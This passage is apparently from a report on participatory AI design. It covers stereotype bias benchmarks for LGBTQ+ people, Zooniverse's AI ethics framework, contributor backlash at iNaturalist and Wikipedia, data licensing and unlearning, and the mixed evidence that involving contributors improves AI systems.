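The researchers read all the answers and picked out the most common stereotypes. They inserted these into 11 sentence templates with different names and identities, which produced 45,540 pairs of sentences. One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". For each sentence, the test adds up how likely the model finds the words that both versions share:

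score = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + log P(w₃) + …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the shared words, and P is the probability the model gives each one in that sentence. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotype about LGBTQ+ people gets the higher score. A model with no preference would get 50.

All 20 models scored above 50. The average was 66.5, meaning that on average they favoured the stereotype about LGBTQ+ people in about two-thirds of the pairs. The averages for the nine identity groups ranged from 60 for "queer" to 76 for "asexual", a difference that a test with only one category would not show.

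The respondents were mostly American and fairly young, and Black, Hispanic and Native American people were underrepresented. The models were small even for 2023. The test needs a model's word probabilities, so it can't be run on a chatbot whose owner doesn't release them. A low score doesn't show that a model is free of stereotypes, since the model may reproduce ones that nobody in the survey mentioned.

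A Dutch version shows that a test's contents depend on whom researchers ask. For *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) translated 171 of the stereotypes and surveyed 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people. They kept 145 and dropped 26 that too few people recognised. The threshold was low. Only six to nine people rated each stereotype, and it could stay if 30 per cent of those with an opinion recognised it. Respondents also supplied 22 new stereotypes, such as having blue hair or constantly changing pronouns.

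Some models in the Dutch study favoured the stereotype in up to 97 per cent of the pairs about transgender people and in as few as 6 per cent of those about gay people. The models, which included some newer ones such as Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, still had an average score of about 50, which on its own would suggest no bias.

### Having a model extract the stereotypes

Reading the survey answers for WinoQueer was slow, and it was distressing because the people best placed to do it belonged to the groups under attack. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could do this reading instead. The researchers gave the model the same survey answers the human readers had, asked it to extract the stereotypes, and told it how many to find in each answer.

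Of the stereotypes the model extracted, 38 per cent were correct and ready to use. Another 22 per cent had the right meaning but needed grammatical fixes. In 31 per cent of cases the model produced a stereotype that wasn't in the answer, and in 6 per cent it reversed the meaning. For example, some lesbian respondents had described being catcalled, and the model turned this into "Lesbians catcall others". Reversals made up 29 per cent of the extractions for lesbians, although that is only 5 out of 17.

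The model also lost detail by reducing most of the answers about queer people's sexuality to a stock phrase about promiscuity. That stereotype is real, but a researcher could have written it down without surveying anyone.

These errors changed which models looked biased. Felkner and colleagues ran the same 20 language models through both versions of the test and calculated R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set accounts for. It was 0.14, so a model's score on one version was a poor guide to its score on the other. For the pairs about lesbians it was zero. Scores on the two versions agreed more closely for a second survey, in which 203 Jewish people described antisemitic stereotypes, with an R² of 0.73.

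GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, and the researchers acknowledged at the time that other models might do better. Today's models would probably confuse a victim with a perpetrator far less often, so the 2024 figures shouldn't count against them. The nearest newer evidence is the GPT-4o rubrics, which were good for the saree and bad for the braille notetaker. But GPT-4o wrote those from general knowledge rather than survey answers, which is a different task. A direct check would give a current model the original 295 responses. Felkner's team would have to run it, because they promised respondents that the full answers would stay confidential.

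## Changing the platform's interface and rules

Felkner's team set a rule about contributors' data when it promised to keep survey answers confidential. Volunteers on large platforms work under many such rules, and the platforms' owners usually write them. The owners also decide what volunteers see on their screens, whether they learn that a model is involved, and who can download their labels. Volunteers have changed some of these decisions through surveys and workshops, and others by protesting.

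### How Zooniverse wrote its AI framework

Some Zooniverse projects had used machine learning for about 15 years before the platform had common rules for it. By 2025, about a third of projects used machine learning. According to Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025), volunteers had used the platform's message boards to raise concerns about ownership, trust and transparency. The staff announced a project, funded by the Kavli Foundation, to write recommendations with volunteers' help.

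They held four online workshops in the second half of 2025. Each brought together a small group that included volunteers, Zooniverse's leaders and outside experts in subjects such as ethics and communication. Before each workshop, the staff sent a survey to everyone on the Zooniverse email list and used the answers to set the agenda. Burgess and Blickhan (2026), in *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*, describe what came of them:

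| Workshop topic | Survey responses | What volunteers raised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and communication | Over 1,000 | Mixed feelings about AI, uneven knowledge of it, requests for clear definitions | Five questions for project teams to answer |
| Ethical approaches | Over 1,400 | Mainly harm to data quality, but also privacy and the environment | Guidance that covers volunteers' use of AI as well as researchers' |
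| Context | Over 1,300 | Views that ranged from excitement to outright mistrust | Emphasis on choice as well as disclosure |
| Data after a project ends | 635 | Companies feeding open data into private models | No change to the open-data policy |

The five questions are known as the "5 Ws": who is responsible for data quality, what AI techniques the project uses, when and where it uses them, and why. The "why" question is the most demanding, because teams must also consider who benefits and what the research would look like without AI.

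After each workshop, a smaller group turned the discussion into proposals, which the participants could correct or add to. Several project teams then tested a draft of the framework. Two of them, Clump Scout II and Dark Energy Explorers, updated their pages and helped find gaps in the recommendations. Zooniverse launched the finished framework on 9 September 2026.

The link between volunteers' concerns and the result is fairly clear, especially for the five questions, but it is hard to tell how widely volunteers shared those concerns. Burgess and Blickhan say the surveys were meant to frame the workshops and were not a research study, and they report no percentages. The four totals can't be added because the same person could have answered every survey. Millions of people have volunteered on Zooniverse, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply.

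Zooniverse thanks 38 workshop participants by name but doesn't identify which were volunteers, so experts may have outnumbered volunteers. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, Zooniverse consulted the survey respondents and gave the workshop participants a larger role, between "include" and "collaborate". Its leadership team kept the final decision and will review the framework every year.

### What project teams must do

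The framework contains principles, commitments by Zooniverse's own staff, and nine recommendations for project teams. The word "recommendations" makes the teams' part sound optional, but Zooniverse words some of its instructions much more strongly than others:

| Strength of the wording | What teams should do |
|---|---|
| Required | Explain on the project's About page exactly why and how it uses AI |
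| Required | Disclose AI-generated text, images, translations or data on the page where they appear |
| Teams' responsibility | Indicate on the home page whether the project uses AI |
| Expected | Publish plans for using and storing data, and report progress if the aim is to train a model |
| Recommended | Label the tasks that involve AI, explain how they check data quality, and give volunteers a way to comment |

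Teams don't have to disclose AI help with grammar or basic copy-editing, but they must explain other uses of AI specifically. Zooniverse gives "we will use the resulting data to train a model" as an example of insufficient detail.

The recommendations are hard to separate from rules, because Zooniverse has also built them into its review of new projects before their official launch. A reviewer could presumably hold up a project that ignored them. The framework lists no penalties, and after launch, enforcement depends largely on volunteers noticing a problem. They can raise it on the project's message board or email Zooniverse, which promises to look into it.

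When a model takes over the easy work, as in Galaxy Zoo, what is left may be too hard for beginners, so Zooniverse suggests training tasks. It also recommends letting volunteers see the context of what they check. For example, someone who corrects a machine's transcription of a single word should be able to open the whole document.

The platform's rules also apply to volunteers, who may not use tools such as ChatGPT to help them classify unless the project explicitly allows it. This rule matches the second survey, in which most people thought such help was never appropriate or appropriate only for very specific tasks. The rule also helps keep volunteers' votes independent.

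The biggest gap is that Zooniverse's guidance for research teams doesn't require projects created before the framework to update their pages, although it encourages them to check. The projects that prompted volunteers' complaints can therefore carry on as before.

A volunteer's choice to avoid AI also has limits, because her labels could still be used to train it. She can pick a project that doesn't use AI, or a task labelled as free of it. But a team that planned no AI can later decide to train a model on her labels, as long as it reports this on its results page. Other people can also train models on them once the data are public.

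In October 2026, Zooniverse (2026) announced experimental sites called Custom Front Ends, which research teams build themselves, partly to try out complex projects that involve machine learning. These sites will get a lighter review than the full Zooniverse one, focused on whether the main functions work. Some will store data in their own databases under their own terms. Zooniverse promises to tell volunteers when they are leaving its platform, but they will have to read separate terms to learn what happens to their work.

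### Designing for neurodivergent volunteers

Disclosures and project instructions help only if people can find and understand them. One autistic volunteer missed something in brackets in a project's guidelines, got a classification wrong, and had a meltdown when they realised. The volunteer stayed away from Zooniverse for a couple of months and later advised projects to "never put important information in parentheses".

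The comment came from a 2024 survey of 7,873 Zooniverse users. Zooniverse's *Neuro-inclusive Digital Citizen Science* (2026) describes how 89 neurodivergent citizen scientists and allies from 11 countries then developed accessibility recommendations for platforms, research teams and science communicators. Members of the group shared their own experience, reviewed existing practice, analysed data and helped write the study.

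Apreleva, Hawthorne Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Accessibility Guidelines For Neuroinclusive Digital Citizen Science*, report that the analysis drew on 84 contributions from the working group and 1,669 responses from the earlier survey. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the two sets of text and produced a list of 91 recommended features in 11 areas. The recommendations include:

- plain instructions with examples, in more than one format
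- an option to skip or flag a task
- adjustable fonts, colours, layout and session limits
- respectful feedback and reassurance about mistakes
- transparency about the research and responsible use of AI
- neurodivergent testers and a say in research decisions

Some of these changes could improve the dataset as well as the volunteers' experience. If the biologists at the wildlife reserve put "label fawns separately" in brackets, some volunteers will miss it and label fawns as deer, and the model will learn the same error. An option to flag confusing pictures would also give the biologists a record of where their instructions fail.

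The group has so far produced a list of 91 recommendations for platforms to adopt, but Apreleva and colleagues did not test whether volunteers stay longer or label more accurately when a project follows it. Some recommendations will probably conflict. For example, more explanation can reassure a volunteer who worries about mistakes but overwhelm one who struggles with long instructions. Adjustable screens solve part of that problem, but someone has to build them. The recommendations will take very different amounts of work, and some, such as moving a sentence out of brackets, take only a minute.

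### iNaturalist and the Google grant

Unlike Zooniverse, which asked volunteers about AI before writing its rules, iNaturalist announced a plan before hearing objections. iNaturalist is a nonprofit platform where people post photographs of wild organisms and help each other identify them. In June 2025 it said it had received $1.5 million from Google's philanthropic arm to build generative AI tools. The money came from a programme in which 20 organisations shared $30 million (Carter, 2025, *Here's the next cohort of the Google.org Accelerator*).

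iNaturalist already had a model that suggested species from photographs. It wanted to add explanations of how to tell similar species apart, based on comments experienced users had written while identifying other people's finds. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that many users objected to the energy and water that generative AI consumes. Others expected it to produce false information, or feared that it would devalue the work of professional taxonomists. Some said they would delete their accounts.

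iNaturalist's director, Scott Loarie, apologised for the poor communication. In iNaturalist's *What is this*, he said that the grant only required a demonstration and that the tool would not join the main site if it didn't help. He also mentioned the possibility of an opt-out. The organisation said that Google would get no special access to users' data, and that it would drop the demonstration if it harmed data quality or had outsized environmental effects.

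The version that iNaturalist (2025) released in December used comments from 32 people: 28 prolific identifiers whom the staff had asked for permission, and 4 staff members. It used an existing Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not train a new one. The staff filtered the comments in several steps:

1. They collected 1,269,580 remarks and comments by the 32 people.
2. They removed very short ones, those on observations not identified to species level, and those about certain species such as humans, cats and dogs. This left 182,287.
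3. They kept species with at least 50 comments from at least 3 people, which left 44,049 comments on 173 species.
4. They chose the top 150 species for the demonstration.

Each summary links to the comments behind it, and users can vote on both. The votes don't change a summary immediately, but the staff said they would use them in the next update. Users can't edit the summaries.

One user's experience with a ladybird, *Hippodamia convergens*, shows why the choice of comments matters. The summary described two converging lines behind the head, so the user began identifying photographs by looking for them, but then learned that two related species can have the same lines. The experts' comments had mostly compared the ladybird with a different genus, so the summary didn't explain how to distinguish it from these relatives. Most of the user's identifications were probably still right, because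 *H. convergens* is more than a hundred times as common on the site as either relative.

Another user, in *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise*, asked why the site didn't just quote the experts, since an expert had to check the summaries anyway. Several people suggested similar alternatives, such as a search tool for useful comments or a wiki. These would have met much the same need without generated text, but a grant for generative AI was an awkward way to pay for them. Not all reactions were hostile, and one identifier said the tool would encourage more detailed comments. Another said that constant praise of AI made identifying feel pointless.

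The protest probably made iNaturalist more careful about consent, but it didn't stop the project. The demonstration is separate from the main site and uses comments only from people who agreed, a stricter rule than the opt-out Loarie had mentioned. iNaturalist had planned a demonstration from the start, so users didn't force it to scale down a finished product. In its plans for 2026, iNaturalist emphasised the core features that experienced users rely on and did not announce that the summaries would move to the main site.

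### Wikipedia's paused summaries

Wikipedia editors got a faster result the same month, when their backlash led the Wikimedia Foundation to pause AI-generated article summaries. The Foundation had announced a two-week trial of the summaries at the top of articles on the mobile site. Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause* reports that readers would have had to opt in, and that the summaries came from Aya, a model made by Cohere. They carried a yellow "unverified" label, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia Pulls Plug on AI Summaries After Editors Revolt* (2025).

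The Wikimedia Foundation wanted to make Wikipedia articles easier to understand by adding AI-generated summaries. It described them as "machine-generated, but editor moderated" (Gizmodo, *Wikipedia Tries to Calm Fury Over New AI-Generated Summaries Proposal*), so the plan depended on the editors' cooperation. Responses on the project's discussion page included "Yuck" and "strongest possible oppose". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* reports that one editor predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. The Foundation paused the trial but said it was still interested in generative AI.

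Wikipedia's volunteer editors also write its content policies, a power that iNaturalist's users lacked. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule allowing the quick deletion of suspected AI-generated articles. In March 2026, they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content, except for copy-editing one's own text and translating from other Wikipedias. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the ban as still in force in October.

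Since autumn 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people when they paste in text that contains hidden traces of a chatbot. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, opposes a direct role for AI in editing. He said in June 2026 that newer models make up less, but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

On Delgado and colleagues' scale, the editors own the policy on article text, but they can only pressure the Foundation, which owns the software. Protest worked quickly here because the Foundation can't easily run an encyclopedia against the wishes of the people who write it.

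Protests are a poor measure of what most contributors think, though. iNaturalist had more than 3.7 million users, and some of the most popular complaints in its forum got about 50 likes. People who welcomed the plan, or didn't care, had little reason to post. The Zooniverse surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree, but they went to everyone on the mailing list and included questions about what people wanted as well as what they opposed.

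### Who may reuse the data

A platform can stop showing a summary within days, but it has much less control over data that other people have downloaded. Zooniverse requires teams to make their classification data open after a private period, normally two years from a project's launch. Open data lets other scientists check results and is less likely to be lost when a laboratory's old hard drive fails. It also lets companies train commercial models on classifications that volunteers contributed to a research project, such as one on penguins.

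Volunteers raised this problem in Zooniverse's fourth survey. When forced to choose between open and closed data, most respondents still leaned towards open. The workshop discussed licences and "preference signals", notices in which the people behind a dataset state how they would like others to use it. Zooniverse concluded that the question was too large and unsettled to resolve alone and left its policy unchanged. That decision is defensible given the survey result, but the choice between open and closed was crude and gave Zooniverse little information about how many people would have preferred something in between.

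A licence is one such compromise, giving everyone permission in advance, subject to conditions. Some Creative Commons licences only require users to credit the source, while others also forbid commercial use. Zooniverse notes that some teams license their data or share it only on request. A non-commercial licence on the wildlife reserve's fox pictures would let a university reuse them but would not let a company sell a fox detector trained on them.

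Conditions on data use are hard to enforce once a model has been trained on the data. Wikipedia's licence requires credit, for example, but a chatbot can answer from what it learned there without mentioning Wikipedia. A volunteer may never find out that a company used her labels, and the company may argue that the law allows training without a licence.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, chose tighter control. It collected recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to build speech recognition, and wrote its own licence for such material, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian rather than its owner, and anyone who wants to use the data needs permission and must use it in ways that benefit Māori. A speaker who trusts Te Hiku can contribute without having to anticipate every company that might later want to use her recordings.

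Guardianship also has drawbacks. Someone has to judge each request, and a researcher with a harmless idea may wait or give up. An organisation holds control, so a speaker who disagrees with its decision depends on how it handles complaints. These drawbacks seem easier to justify for a language whose speakers have good reason to worry about outsiders profiting from it than for pictures of galaxies.

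Every arrangement depends on contributors knowing what they have given. In *Talking Metadata*, Thuermer, Koesten and Simperl (2023) studied four citizen science projects through documents, interviews and a survey. They found that participants had limited awareness of the metadata they supplied, such as locations and email addresses, and of the privacy risks. A farmer who agrees to share a photograph of a fox may not realise that the file also shows where she lives. The researchers also found that organisers who understood the risks could explain them successfully, so projects can fix this problem.

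### Withdrawing data from a trained model

Consent usually includes a right to withdraw, but the effect of withdrawing depends on the stage of the project. Before training, a project can delete a volunteer's label, and this may change little. If all five volunteers labelled a picture "fox", deleting one label leaves the majority label unchanged, but if three chose "fox" and two chose "jackal", deleting one "fox" label creates a tie.

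Deleting a volunteer's data from the dataset after training doesn't change the model, and none of the model's internal numbers comes from that volunteer's data alone. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* lists the difficulty of tracing or removing data from trained models among the problems that distinguish AI from tools such as camera traps and drones.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the volunteer's data. That may take little computation for a small wildlife classifier but an enormous amount for a large language model. Methods called machine unlearning try to reduce the computation needed. In one approach, developers divide the data into, say, ten parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. If all of a volunteer's photographs are in one part, the developers have to retrain only that part's model.

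This works only if the developers plan for it. Suppose they instead scatter her 50 photographs at random. The chance that a particular part contains none of them is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5 per cent

She would then almost certainly have photographs in nearly every part, and the developers would save almost nothing. They need to group the data by contributor before training starts, so they also need to record who supplied what. Even perfect unlearning can't delete a copy of the data that somebody else downloaded the year before.

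iNaturalist's users argued about the social side of withdrawal. In *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise*, one person maintained that accepting the site's terms was "all or nothing", so anyone who objected to AI use should delete their account. Users can also delete their own comments, but another post warned that mass deletion would wreck conversations that other people had contributed to. Because the demonstration summarised comments without training a new model on them, iNaturalist could in principle honour a withdrawal by leaving that person's comments out of the next update.

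### A ledger of contributions

People can't withdraw a contribution, or find out whether anyone acted on it, without a record of where it went. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani proposes a "participation ledger" that software can read and outsiders can audit. The ledger gives each contribution an identifier and records the terms on which the person gave it. For example, a community group could let developers use its prompts to test a model but not to train one.

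The ledger links contributions to changes in the system, and changes to tests that developers can repeat. At the wildlife reserve, it might work like this:

1. A volunteer asks for a raccoon dog label, and the ledger records her request and her consent terms.
2. The biologists add the label and link the change to her request.
3. They attach a test, such as 50 pictures of raccoon dogs with a minimum score.
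4. Developers run the test on every new version of the model and record the result.
5. If a later version fails, a representative of the volunteers can ask the biologists to pause the model until they fix it.

If the biologists ignored the request, anyone who checked the ledger could see that the entry had no link to a change. The power to request a pause comes from a "capability voucher", which works only if the organisation running the system has agreed to honour it. "Participation credits" would record when a test continues to be useful, so that an organisation could pay or thank the people who contributed it.

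Mushkani compared the proposal with the public documents of four urban AI projects. Three clearly described how they recruited people, but only one specified payment terms. All four mentioned consent or privacy, but not in enough detail to determine whether a new use was allowed. None fully documented the links between contributions and changes. Contributors can't check whether a project ignored them if the documents are missing, though missing documents don't prove that it did.

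Mushkani showed that software could validate sample entries in the proposed ledger but did not report using it in a working public service. The ledger records what developers say they changed and why, so a team could link a popular request to a change it had already planned. The repeatable tests would show whether the model's behaviour changed, but not who suggested the change. Mushkani warns that organisations might fill in the fields for show or use the records to track people who complain.

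The ledger can also conflict with withdrawal. Auditors need a history that nobody can change without detection, while a person who withdraws may want every record of her involvement deleted. Mushkani suggests using pseudonyms and storing references to contributions instead of the contributions themselves. The project could then delete her recording and keep an entry showing that it existed. In a village with six volunteers, however, that entry might still identify her.

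## Evidence that participation improves results

A ledger can show that a volunteer's request led to a change in a model, but not that the change improved it. Testing for improvement requires comparing the model with the one the project would have built without the volunteer. Few projects have tried this, and a fair comparison is difficult to set up.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose the biologists at the wildlife reserve want to know whether workshops with volunteers lead to a better wolf detector. They could train two detectors at the same time and for the same task, with volunteers helping to design only one of them. This would be a fairer test than comparing the new detector with last year's, because the new one was also trained on another year of pictures.

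Both versions also need the same amount of staff time. If each gets 100 hours and the workshops take 40, the workshop version has 60 hours left for checking labels and adjusting the model. If the biologists instead add the 40 hours to the 100, the workshop version might perform better only because people worked on it for longer.

A single pair of detectors is weak evidence, because one observant volunteer could decide the result. Testing on more pictures reduces the effect of chance in which pictures were used, but not in who came to the workshop. With 20 reserves, researchers could pick 10 at random to hold workshops and compare their results with those of the other 10. They could add a third group in which volunteers attend meetings but the biologists ignore their suggestions, to separate the effect of being consulted from the effect of having influence. That would be deliberate participation-washing,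 so the volunteers would have to agree beforehand that their suggestions might be ignored.

Biologists and volunteers should choose the measure of success together. Biologists might pick overall accuracy, which hides failures on rare animals, while volunteers might pick accuracy on the animals they added to the list. Before training starts, the two groups could agree to count how many wolf visits confirmed by tracks or DNA set off an alert, and how many false alerts rangers receive.

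### When contributors define success

If contributors shape a system and also define success, the test can become circular. Suppose volunteers and biologists disagree about 20 of 100 test pictures because the volunteers count half a tail as a fox and the biologists want to see more of the animal. If one model learns the volunteers' labels perfectly and another learns the biologists', each scores 100 per cent on its own group's labels and 80 per cent on the other's. Each group can then conclude that its own model is 20 points better.

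Having a community judge a system it helped design matters little if the model is supposed to learn that community's judgement. Wikipedia's editors decide what counts as damage to an article, so a model that disagrees with them is wrong for their purposes. The test is still more convincing if the judges are not the members who shaped the system and don't know which system produced which answer. Even then, the result doesn't show that anyone outside the community would agree. If the question has a factual answer, such as whether an animal is a fox, checking the model's answers is better evidence than the contributors' approval.

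The evidence from WeBuildAI, a food donation project, is partly circular because the researchers judged the algorithm by factors such as poverty and distance, which participants had already given weight to. This is a reasonable check that the software did what people asked, but it doesn't measure whether fewer people went hungry.

### What the cases measured

"Better results" can mean a more accurate model, closer agreement with a community's judgement, more use and trust, or benefits to the contributors. A project can achieve some of these without the others.

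| Outcome | Case | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy and test scores | Gravity Spy | Volunteers' examples trained a model nearly as accurate as the experts' | Experts' examples, with different test images |
| Model accuracy and test scores | ORBIT | Blind people's videos improved recognition of such videos | Models trained on ordinary images |
| Model accuracy and test scores | braindr | Weighted volunteer ratings closely matched experts' | Unweighted ratings and specialised software |
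| Model accuracy and test scores | Collective Constitutional AI | Less measured bias, with no clear loss of ability | Same model with the company's principles |
| Fit with a community's judgement | Wikibench | The older model matched editors' labels better | Two existing models |
| Fit with a community's judgement | Rubrics for cultural images | Rubrics mostly matched participants' views | No separate group |
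| Fit with a community's judgement | Labels for ableist language | Annotators agreed more after changing the scheme | Earlier rounds only |
| Use and trust | WeBuildAI | Participants said they trusted the algorithm more | None for trust; dispatchers' decisions for donations |
| Benefit to contributors | Masakhane | Members learned to build translation models | None |
| Benefit to contributors | Feminicide news project | Most feedback on pay was positive | None |

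Several of these comparisons have little to do with design. The braindr volunteers rated scans for a system that researchers had designed, and the Wikipedia editors designed a test for models that already existed. Galaxy Zoo and Snapshot Serengeti had the best random assignment, but they used it to test the effects of messages and blank pictures. Other projects, such as Common Voice with its new accent question, made changes but didn't measure any of the four outcomes.

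Collective Constitutional AI comes closest to a fair test because the researchers changed only the principles and used standard tests that the public hadn't written. But they had only one list of principles from the public and one from the company, so they couldn't isolate the effect of involving the public. They also didn't compare the cost of producing the two lists.

### Earlier research on office software

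Researchers have studied participation in workplace software for much longer than in AI. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, Jun He and William King (2008) present a meta-analysis of 82 studies. They call the overall benefit minimal to moderate, with a stronger effect on people's attitudes and behaviour than on productivity.

Other reviews are also inconclusive. *The effect of user engagement on system success* (1999) covers 25 studies and reports that participation correlated moderately with four of six measures of success, including system quality, use and satisfaction. Bachore and Zhou's *A Critical Review of the Role of User Participation in IS Success* (2009) examines 46 studies to explain why their results were mixed.

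A correlation can't show that participation caused a project's success. A well-run project with time to spare may both consult its users and produce good software. If a study asks the same people how much they took part and how satisfied they are, those who feel good about their employer may give high answers to both. The review by He and King also raises the possibility that participation changes attitudes largely because academics and consultants have emphasized it so much. The same could be true of participatory AI, which also has many advocates.

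They advise designing participation around the intended result. To get people to accept a system, participation should make them feel psychologically involved. To improve productivity, it should give developers knowledge they lack, as the people who helped write the rubrics for cultural objects did. The size of the effect may not be the same for volunteers, who can leave, as for office workers, who often have to use the software their employer buys.

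### Experiments that are unsafe to rely on

Two field experiments from 1997 appear to provide the fair test of participation that was missing. *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development* (Hunton and Beeler, 1997) followed 516 clerical workers over 19 months while a new accounting application was in development. Some had no voice, some could express views but not influence the outcome, and some could influence it. The group with influence improved the most in both attitude and performance. Workers with a voice but no influence improved more in attitude than those with no voice, but not in performance.

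James Hunton also co-wrote *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness* (1997), which reports a randomised experiment where 144 data entry clerks helped develop a payroll screen. The more say they had, the better they performed.

Hunton's later record makes these favorable results hard to trust. A 2014 investigation by Bentley University, his former employer, concluded that he had fabricated data in two papers (Retraction Watch, *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding*, 2015). Retraction Watch also reported that the university's ethics officer wrote that all his research there "must now be considered suspect". He later reached 37 retractions. The American Accounting Association withdrew 25 of his articles, written between 1996 and 2013 (dates from Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused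 of Misconduct*).

This doesn't prove that the 1997 data are false, and his co-authors may have done nothing wrong. But the claim that influence improves performance, while merely being heard does not, needs support from an independent experiment. Reviews of the older literature may include his studies, which is another reason to treat their averages with caution.

### Small adjustments and willingness to use a model

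There is much better evidence that people use a model more when they have some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran three experiments for *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) in which people predicted real students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

The first experiment had 288 participants. Among those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model. This rose to 76 per cent among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

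The second experiment tested how much control its 816 participants needed before they would use the model. Of those who couldn't change its forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use it, compared with 71 per cent of those who could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles. Among those who could adjust them by only 2 percentiles, which makes almost no difference to a forecast, 68 per cent chose it.

People with some control also made smaller errors, but not because they improved the model. In the third experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to different methods for a first round of forecasts and let them choose a method for the second. These were the average errors in the second round:

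| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows was not significant. In the first round, where assignment was random, people who could adjust freely did significantly worse than those who had to use the model as it was.

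The gain came from more people using the model. Suppose that it has an average error of 18 and that people working alone have an average error of 24.5. If 32 per cent use the model, the group's average error is:

(0.32 × 18) + (0.68 × 24.5) ≈ 22.4

If 76 per cent use it, and their adjustments make it neither better nor worse, the average becomes:

(0.76 × 18) + (0.24 × 24.5) ≈ 19.6

The group's error falls by almost 3 percentiles although the model is the same. This is a benefit if the model is better than the people it advises, but if it is worse, the same sense of control would lead more people to follow its mistakes.

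The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a supplementary experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task, predicting hourly bike rentals. The preregistered study had 280 participants. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 51.1 per cent chose to use it, compared with 73.9 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. Charts showing how the model worked made no significant difference to this choice. Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions, so people can sometimes correct a model's mistakes.

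These experiments tested control over a finished model's output. The participants had no say in its purpose, data or design, so the findings apply more directly to the food charity's dispatchers, who choose from the algorithm's recommendations, than to volunteers who write a label scheme. The findings also give developers who only want people to use a system a reason to offer users trivial control.

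### Trust without accuracy

People's trust in a model depends on what they see and feel as well as on how often the model is right. Magana Arango and Shilton distinguish trust, which is a property of people, from trustworthiness, which is a property of a system, and call the link between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". For example, a volunteer may trust a wolf detector more because she met the biologists and they listened to her. Her trust doesn't make the detector more accurate, and if one in five of its alerts is false, trusting it may lead her to stop checking them.

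Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, kept a system's accuracy at 80 per cent to separate people's feelings about it from its performance. In the first of three experiments, 107 people reviewed three rounds of images in which a supposed AI had marked human faces. Some only said whether each image was marked correctly, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. Some believed the system was learning from their feedback, although it never changed.

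On average, people thought the system had become less accurate by the third round. Those who corrected the boxes viewed the change more negatively than those who didn't. The researchers suspect that the work of fixing obvious errors made them more memorable. Whether people believed that the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

The second and third experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's answers, and some also changed the list of words that best explained each answer, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. This time participants thought the program was getting better, both in a group of 144 online workers and in a group of 94 students, though it had not improved. The impression was no stronger among those who gave feedback.

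Feedback had no significant effect on trust in any of the three experiments. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that feedback lowered trust in the face task, which the team found in its earlier study but not in the expanded one. The difference in estimated accuracy between the two feedback groups was borderline, and the researchers count it as not significant.

The experiments show that people can be wrong, in either direction, about whether a system is improving. Co-design projects therefore still need to measure improvement when participants report it. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision more if the leader considered their input, and less if the leader ignored it. Asking for advice and then ignoring it may therefore be worse for trust than not asking.

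### Humanitarian and mental health projects

Evidence is thinner in settings where participation might matter most. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, began a project with Red Cross societies in Nepal and Cameroon to involve local communities and first responders in designing AI tools for emergencies. Nesta's *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation* (2021) is a briefing paper written to prepare for the project, so it proposes an approach but reports no test results.

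The paper's review of existing projects found almost no examples in which people directly affected by an AI system helped to create the model at any stage. Co-creation usually meant technical teams working with the system's frontline users. Nesta's staff expected to struggle with the "lack of good practice and evidence" on which methods work. Their first question for anyone planning such a project is who defines the process and what counts as success. A fair test of participation has to start with the same question.

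In theory, co-created citizen science projects benefit contributors more than contributory ones, because people who help design the research can ask about things that matter to them. Testing this requires knowing who did what, which projects often fail to report. Todowede, Lewandowski and colleagues (2023), in *Best practice guidelines for citizen science in mental health research*, screened 14,063 documents and found nine eligible studies, all from rich countries. Contributors' involvement ranged from less than ten minutes to a year.

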